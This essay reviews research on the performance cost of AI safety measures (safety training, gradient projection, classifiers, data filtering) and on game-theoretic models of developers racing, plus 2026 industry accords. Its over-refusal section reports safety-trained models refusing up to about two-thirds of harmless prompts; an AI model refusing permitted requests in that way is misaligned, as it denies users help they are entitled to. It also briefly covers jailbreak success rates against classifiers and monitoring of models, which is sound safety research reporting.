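In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 with human feedback lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining data into this training greatly reduced the declines. That year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the same kind of training made small models score worse on a wide range of tests, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

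Lin and colleagues compared several remedies in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the best was model merging, which averages the model's parameters from before and after training. But merging can also undo some of the safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging raised a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B's score for following instructions from 51.9 to 60.4, but lowered its safety score on a test of harmful requests from 95.5 to 73.4.

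### Large losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly damage their reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. DirectRefusal had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the other dataset, a sample from SafeChain, had long chains of thought.

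| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it came from. The loss from SafeChain is less certain, because three problems account for almost half of the 7.1-point fall in the average. The average gives equal weight to 500 maths problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and the 30 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, on which the model went from 12 correct answers to 9.

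Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments can't establish that, because they tested only two datasets and one training recipe, with no ordinary reasoning problems mixed in. When they trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell by 8 points and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. That model didn't become safer, so a gain in safety can't explain its loss of ability. Like an upper bound on regret, a measured drop shows how much one method loses, and another method might lose less.

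### The same refusals in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a better method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They suspected that the damage came from training a model on text written by another model or a person, which differs from what the model would write itself. So they asked the model to rephrase each chain of thought and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text when the rephrased version was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it.

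They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rephrased text | Safety, original text | Safety, rephrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

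With DirectRefusal, rephrasing recovered 30 of the 39 points lost but lowered safety by 3 points. With R1-ACT, it recovered 21 of 37 points and safety didn't change. Most of the original loss on these two datasets therefore came from the wording of the training data. With STAR-1, however, rephrasing recovered only 3 of 17 points, and with all three datasets the model remained 9 to 16 points below its original score. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a better method could recover.

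The test's token limit may also account for some of the remainder. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the chain of thought and the answer together. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the reasoning model s1.1-7B scored 28.7 even before safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write long chains of thought, scored 57.4. The reasoning model probably ran out of tokens on many questions, in which case the scores partly measure how briefly a model reasons.

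### Steering training away from capabilities

In Young's geometric account, a developer can make a model safer without changing a capability by moving the model in a direction at right angles to that capability. Several recent training methods apply a similar idea. They take the safety gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves safety fastest, and remove the part that would disturb other abilities.

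Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer of the model computes on ordinary tasks. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, W. Suppose the columns of another matrix, K, are the inputs that reach the layer when the model works on ordinary examples. If safety training changes W by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

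(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK.

The layer's output on those examples then stays exactly the same. In practice, ordinary tasks make at least slight use of almost every direction, so Niu and colleagues allow changes in directions that those tasks hardly use. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the kinds of task in the sample of 1,000 common sense, maths and coding examples.

The table shows scores before and after this training. Higher is better except in the last row, which gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

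| Test | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 27.6 | 27.1 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| Olympiad problems | 5.7 | 5.0 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 13.4 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |

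Maths and coding scores hardly changed. The clearest loss was Llama's 3-point drop in instruction following. SafeRLHF, an older method in the same comparison, lowered Qwen's score on competition maths from 74.8 to 44.6 and more than doubled the success rate of harmful requests. This is another case in which a model lost ability without becoming safer on that test.

These results measure the effect of extra safety training on performance. Both models had already gone through alignment training at the companies that made them, so the comparison leaves out any ability they lost then.

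The method also replaces the KL penalty that usually keeps a model close to its starting point. When Niu and colleagues used the penalty instead, it protected general abilities but lost much of the safety gain. Projection avoided most of that loss, and each training step took about a fifth less time. Some conflict between safety and general abilities remained, since using more ordinary examples to decide which directions to protect preserved more of the model's abilities but made it less safe.

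Sun, Zhang and colleagues protect directions in the space of all the model's parameters. Every few steps, their method computes gradients on small samples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along them, a step called projection. The results were mixed. Two stages of ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, another test of following instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9, but with projection the score was 64.0. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 without projection and to 70.6 with it. For Llama3.1-8B, projection recovered 60 percent of the loss on IFEval, but a safety score based on real conversations was 45.8 with projection and 59.4 without it. Training with projection took 61 percent longer than ordinary training in the one time comparison they report.

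Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise their ten tests by averaging the percentage changes from the starting model. By this measure, projection raises Qwen's overall gain from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. But 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from a single test of factual questions, on which Qwen originally got 3.3 percent right. Ordinary safety training reduced that to 0.5 percent, while projection kept it at 3.0 percent. The average treats the fall of less than 3 percentage points as an 84 percent loss, which outweighs much larger point changes in other scores. The researchers advise reading the average alongside the individual results.

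### A coding loss behind a steady average

When a safety gradient also helps other abilities, there is no reason to remove the helpful part. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore projects the safety gradient only when it points against a gradient that improves reasoning. For example, if the reasoning gradient points along the second of two axes, a safety gradient of (3, −2) becomes (3, 0), while (3, 2) stays as it is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' method would turn both into (3, 0) if it protected that axis.

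SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data and rewards the model for assessing whether a request is harmful. It raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe this as effectively eliminating the safety tax.

The score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two coding tests, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that the average does not show. Without the projection step the score was 32.5, so projection recovered only about a sixth of the loss. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the LiveCodeBench score rose slightly, but the general knowledge score fell from 67.7 to 64.6.

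It is hard to tell how much of this is chance. The LiveCodeBench scores are all multiples of 1/166, so the test probably had 166 problems and the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer than before. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much. But all six other training methods in the comparison also lowered this model's score, which suggests a real loss unless its original score was high by chance.

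Such uncertainty is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which could no longer separate the leading models well. On such a benchmark, a model can lose some ability with little change in its score.

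### Refusing harmless requests

Tests of maths and coding also don't measure over-refusal, a drawback of safety training that users notice quickly. A safety-trained model may refuse requests that only sound dangerous, so researchers test it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table gives results from Sun, Liu and colleagues for several versions of a reasoning model. The safety score is the average score on two tests that use harmful requests.

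| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with training against over-refusal | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The safest versions refuse many harmless prompts, and the version that refuses the fewest is barely safer than the original. But the last version refuses far fewer harmless prompts than RealSafe-R1 and is nearly as safe. It learned from harmless examples to check a request, conclude that it was harmless, and answer it.

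Even so, it refuses almost five times as many harmless prompts as the original model. The safety scores reported with SAVeR²'s maths and coding results also match those of the version without this extra training, so the model that seemed to lose almost no performance on maths and coding was apparently one that refused nearly half of these harmless prompts.

The percentages don't predict how often ordinary users would meet a refusal, because researchers chose the prompts to be confusing. A typical example is asking how to kill a process on a computer. Developers have to look at real conversations to find out how often refusals happen in practice.

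### Screening conversations with classifiers

Anthropic has made that measurement for a different kind of safeguard. Its constitutional classifiers are programs separate from the chatbot, which they leave unchanged. They monitor what users send and what the chatbot writes, and block exchanges that look harmful. They learn from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules under which the chatbot may, for instance, help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

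Since the classifiers don't change the chatbot itself, they can't reduce its ability at maths. They do require extra computation and block some harmless conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, which is also its tax on Leike's measure. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or close to zero. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

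Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs much less compute. Its first stage, called a probe, uses signals that the chatbot already computes while it writes. The probe adds so little computation that it can screen every exchange, and only suspicious ones go on to a more powerful classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

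The new system adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38 percent. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computation, but this is relative to a classifier that Anthropic built during development and that used more computation.

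The new system also gave better protection. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one strategy that defeated it on all the target questions. The 23.7 percent overhead came from an early design, and a developer who assumed that safety required that much overhead would have overestimated it more than twentyfold.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. Their lighter filter removed only those that a small language model also flagged. They could apply either filter to the main stage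 of training and to a shorter final stage.

Creating and running the most compute-intensive combination of filters took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. Every filtered model trained on the same amount of text as the unfiltered one.

| Filter in main stage, final stage | Dangerous biology | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
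| Strict, strict | 29.9 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Strict, light | 30.4 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Light, light | 30.5 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| Light, strict | 31.0 | 43.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 |

Guessing would give a score of about 25 on the dangerous biology questions, so the strictest filter removed about two-thirds of the model's above-chance score. The filter was meant to cause that loss, so it makes no sense to count it against the filter. But a drop in MMLU score could include some of the intended loss, because some MMLU subjects overlap with the filtered material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored the models without four of those subjects, including virology and college biology, and saw no apparent overall loss outside biology.

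The average score on general benchmarks rose in three of the four filtered models, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of the largest rise comes from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and MMLU scores fell slightly in every filtered model. With only one model for each combination, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

A more serious worry is that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The strict filter removed more than 8 percent of all documents, and its list included ordinary medical terms such as "memory B cells" and "microcephaly". A model trained on the filtered data could be less useful to an immunologist and still do well on tests of school biology and common sense.

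Filtering is harder to undo with later training than most safety training is. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work better for specific facts than for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

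Other developers have found similarly small losses in performance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data for Anthropic's experimental models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to chance, and the models kept their useful abilities. If a model scored 55 percent on a test where guessing gives 25, this reduction would lower its score to about 45, so it would still retain much of its knowledge of the subject.

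Much of the harm that data filtering does to useful abilities may come from removing whole documents for the sake of a few passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares this with removing only the tokens related to the unwanted abilities. Filtering by token reduced those abilities just as much and did less damage to the ones developers wanted to keep.

Even precise data filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who need it to develop vaccines. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which puts such knowledge in a module that a developer could leave on for approved researchers and switch off for everyone else. With the module off, GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the largest of these models is small by commercial standards.

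## How the cost of safety affects competing developers

When several companies sell similar models, a safeguard that slightly lowers one model's performance can cause a much larger drop in its developer's market share. The size of the drop depends on how strongly customers, investors and staff favour the best model. Economists describe this with a contest function, a formula that calculates each rival's chance of winning from all the rivals' performance.

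Suppose two competing developers perform equally well until one adopts a safeguard that lowers its performance by 2 percent. If each developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance, the careful developer's chance falls from 50 percent to 0.98/1.98, or 49.5 percent. If the chance is proportional to the 20th power of performance, it falls to about 40 percent, because 0.98^20 is about 0.67, and 0.67/1.67 is about 0.40.

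| Chances proportional to | After a 2% loss | After a 0.1% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| Its 20th power | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Its 100th power | 11.7% | 47.5% |

A developer's decision to adopt the safeguard therefore depends on the type of contest as well as the tax. Suppose a catastrophe would leave both developers with nothing, and the chance of avoiding one is 90 percent without the safeguard. In the proportional contest, a developer gains by adopting the safeguard alone if it raises that chance to 91 percent. In the 20th-power contest, a developer that adopts it alone is worse off even if it removes all the risk, because a 40 percent chance of winning a safe prize is worth 0.40, while a 50 percent chance of winning a prize with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is worth 0.45. If both developers adopt the safeguard, each keeps its 50 percent chance of winning and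 benefits from the lower risk.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Full safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point, and μ measures how much teams differ in capability compared with that reduction. The teams' enmity towards each other, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

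Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent. But if μ is 2, two teams take every precaution, although precautions reduce their performance as much as before. So developers may accept the full performance loss without a rule requiring it, as long as skill matters enough compared with cutting corners.

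Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk in this model. With two teams, an enmity (e) of 1 and μ at 1.5, the risk is 25 percent when no team knows any team's capability, 50 percent when each knows only its own, and 52 percent when everyone knows everyone's. Teams that know they are weak take larger risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces its safety level to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so the leader is careful only when its lead is large.

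*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

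Staying in the race to build AGI can be rational even when the winner should expect a loss, because a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of earning the winner 10 and a 60 percent chance of costing every firm 10. The winner's expected payoff is −2. If leaving doesn't change the risk, a firm that leaves the race to its one rival can expect −6, while a firm that stays, with an even chance of winning, can expect −4.

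### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Developers buy their computing power, so its price also affects how they race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that a developer's chance of winning is proportional to its performance. If it spends X_p units of computing on performance and X_s on safety, then

performance p = B × X_p^β, and safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

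Here, s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more computing power. Jensen and colleagues treat θ as the size of the safety tax. When θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. θ can be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

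If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing spent on both doubles performance. It also raises the odds of safety by 41 percent if θ is 0.5, but halves them if θ is 2. This is why, among identical developers, more expensive computing raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria numerically, so this rule summarises their calculations and the scaling argument but has not been fully proved.

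Their θ is closer to Cotton-Barratt's idea of a tax that changes with capability than to the alignment tax as most writers define it. At θ = 0, safety no longer gets harder as performance rises, but the developer must still pay for the computing in X_s.

A government might instead subsidise one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the developer can both win easily and spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the most cautious developer usually reduces the risk if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often increases the risk if it is only somewhat more cautious.

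### Restraint when rivals can respond

In these models, developers make their choices once. Real companies can watch each other and adjust, which sometimes lets them slow down without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

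Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms develop at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, profits grow by 10 percent a year. As long as developing at full speed carries a constant disaster risk of less than 10 percent a year, both firms expect to earn more that way than if they both slow down, so they have no shared interest in restraint. A society that considered more than the firms' profits would tolerate far less risk.

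Whether the two firms race or show lasting restraint, called pacing, depends partly on the level of risk. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. Pacing can last because a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so pulling ahead adds danger and gives only a temporary advantage.

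Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when that research almost keeps up with full-speed development. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms that stop can't restart, and some firms might never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. If each thinks this is less likely, stopping immediately is also an equilibrium. Faster detection of a rival's decision to stop usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

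Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises risk, while in these two models transparency mostly reduces it. The results are compatible because the races differ in length. In a race with a single decision, learning that a rival is close behind only gives a firm a reason to take fewer precautions. In a longer race, a firm that can see its rival slow down can safely slow down too.

### A scenario for the final stretch

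*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. The paper's numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate the risk from any real lab. They start from the AI Futures Project's judgments that this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model therefore assumes the fast race and shows what might slow the labs down.

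A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The rate r counts N times because each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates. The remaining term comes from the contest, in which a month's head start raises a lab's odds of winning by about κ (7.5 percent) and the prize is a share π (half) of the industry's value. With three labs, the requirement totals 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, all labs arrive together, so nobody gains a head start and the requirement falls to r, which is 33 times lower.

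| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the best common pace | 0.06%, others 35% | 57% |
| All labs spend 25% on safety and race | 75% | 54% |
| Best common pace with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Best common pace | 0.06% | 6% |

In the other rows, every lab spends 5 percent of its computing on safety. Raising that share to 25 percent at every lab lowers the risk by 21 points, while the best common speed limit lowers it by 69. If one lab adopts that limit alone, the risk falls by only 27 percent as much, because its rivals slow down only partly.

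The comparison favors the common rule, however, because the best common pace nearly halts capability research and extends the time to arrival from 18 months to 69. If a common rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, only 7 percentage points lower than with a larger safety share. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a delay of several years, which few governments would impose.

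The weak effect of extra safety computing is also partly due to an assumption in Gan's model that half of what labs learn about safety needs no dedicated computing, while the other half grows with the square root of the computing they devote to it. Devoting five times as much computing therefore speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

At a lower starting risk of 25 percent, the gap between racing and the best common pace shrinks from 69 points to 21. Gan's ranking stays the same, but the argument for a drastic slowdown depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is.

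Labs would also slow to the common pace if each published every capability finding immediately, since none could get ahead. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

### Whether cheaper safety buys more speed

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Jensen and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Trager and others on the trade-off between safety and performance, give the example of a self-driving mode that a company can enable only on highways or also on city streets. City driving makes the product more useful but harder to keep safe. A company that found a cheap way to prevent crashes might therefore enable the mode on city streets and lose some of the safety gain.

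In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs did not speed up. But labs raise the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the speedup cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

Most of the gain remains, so the result is not an argument against making safety research more productive. It also doesn't clearly show that labs trade the gain for speed, since they speed up even more, to 95 percent, when Gan makes safety research 25 percent *less* productive. In the model, labs' speed depends on how much safety another month of delay would add, and near the starting point that amount falls whether productivity rises or falls. Nobody has yet measured whether real AI companies behave this way.

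### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants in a simplified race. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and tied players split it.

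Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. Someone who always played unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Someone who played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The experiment supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and those who took more risks in a separate test weren't significantly more likely to choose it. The payoffs may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize unless there is a setback, and the risk of a setback is only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90 percent. That one choice is therefore worth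 90 on average, compared with 50 for a tie.

Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so or when they were behind. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

The finding about falling behind is the weaker of the two. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis was exploratory and can't show causes, but the paper's title uses the word "drives", which implies a cause. The experiment also gave players no reason to worry about harming anyone else, and real companies have boards, regulators and reputations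 to consider.

### What developers have agreed to

Developers have said that their caution depends on their rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Such a clause limits how much a careful developer can lose. But if every developer adopts one, a single careless company can weaken everyone's safeguards, much as one unsafe choice tended to follow another in the experiment.

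Company leaders have also said they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

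In September 2026 Amodei called publicly for slower development of the most advanced AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

The agreement that followed left speed alone. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

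- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

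Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. This follows from the model's assumption that audits can affect only safety effort. In practice, audits could slow the race if they showed each company how fast the others were moving, because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's capabilities. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

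Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

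### Common rules, for and against

The main argument for a common rule, as in the contest example, is that a safeguard no developer can adopt alone without falling behind may benefit all of them if they adopt it together. This also explains why a company might sincerely ask for regulation requiring safeguards that it doesn't adopt voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago article that calls for industry-wide rules may not be purely public-spirited, since common limits relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up.

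Critics see Amodei's proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves, for example by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, used this term for Amodei's November plan, according to the Axios article "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

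In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its terms. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's influence over the rules, but only a weak reason to oppose having rules, since a legislature can accept the argument for a common limit and write the details without Anthropic.

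A leading company would favour common safety rules whether it wanted to escape the race or to protect its position, so its support doesn't reveal its motive. The content of a proposal is better evidence. Expensive paperwork required of every developer burdens small ones most, while a waiting period for only the most advanced models mainly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up.

The race models can't settle this dispute. In most of them, fewer competitors mean less risk, so the loss of competitors that worries critics of regulatory capture counts as a benefit. But the models leave out higher prices and the political power of a few large companies, which are the main reasons to worry about that loss.

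In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and argued for disciplining developers through product liability instead of a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

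Liability can make a developer pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. In Gan's scenario, if each lab counted all the danger that its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even with the contest unchanged. Liability would achieve this only if courts could make labs bear the full cost of the harm they cause. Courts can do this for a faulty product, but they can't collect damages from a company that a catastrophe has destroyed, and a lab that expects to be bankrupt has little reason to fear larger damages.

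The models give less support to advising worried companies to slow down alone. In Gan's scenario, restraint by a single lab achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint by every lab would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model rivals should also slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a drastic slowdown, but they may respond to a slight one by slowing down, speeding up or not changing, depending on how valuable the prize is.

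Common rules also have practical problems. A lab that secretly breaks a speed limit gains more when everyone else obeys it, so the rule needs inspectors who can detect cheating quickly. Competitors who meet to agree on limits may break antitrust law, and Gan raises this concern even about the accord's regular meetings on safety standards. A national rule doesn't bind foreign developers, and if one of them is close behind, the country that slows down is in the same position as a single cautious lab. Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Under Gan's best common pace, any cures that advanced AI might bring would arrive more than four years later, a loss that the model doesn't include.

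These problems are most serious for strict limits on development speed. Shared standards for testing and auditing are easier to verify and cause little delay, so they need much less international agreement.

### Why free measures spread and delays don't

If a safeguard adds no expense and doesn't reduce performance, a developer can adopt it without falling behind, however intense the competition. Rivals then don't need to agree to use it or be assured that others will. They only have to know the safeguard exists and think it worth the effort. The least expensive safeguards that researchers have measured come close to this, adding around 1 percent to computing costs.

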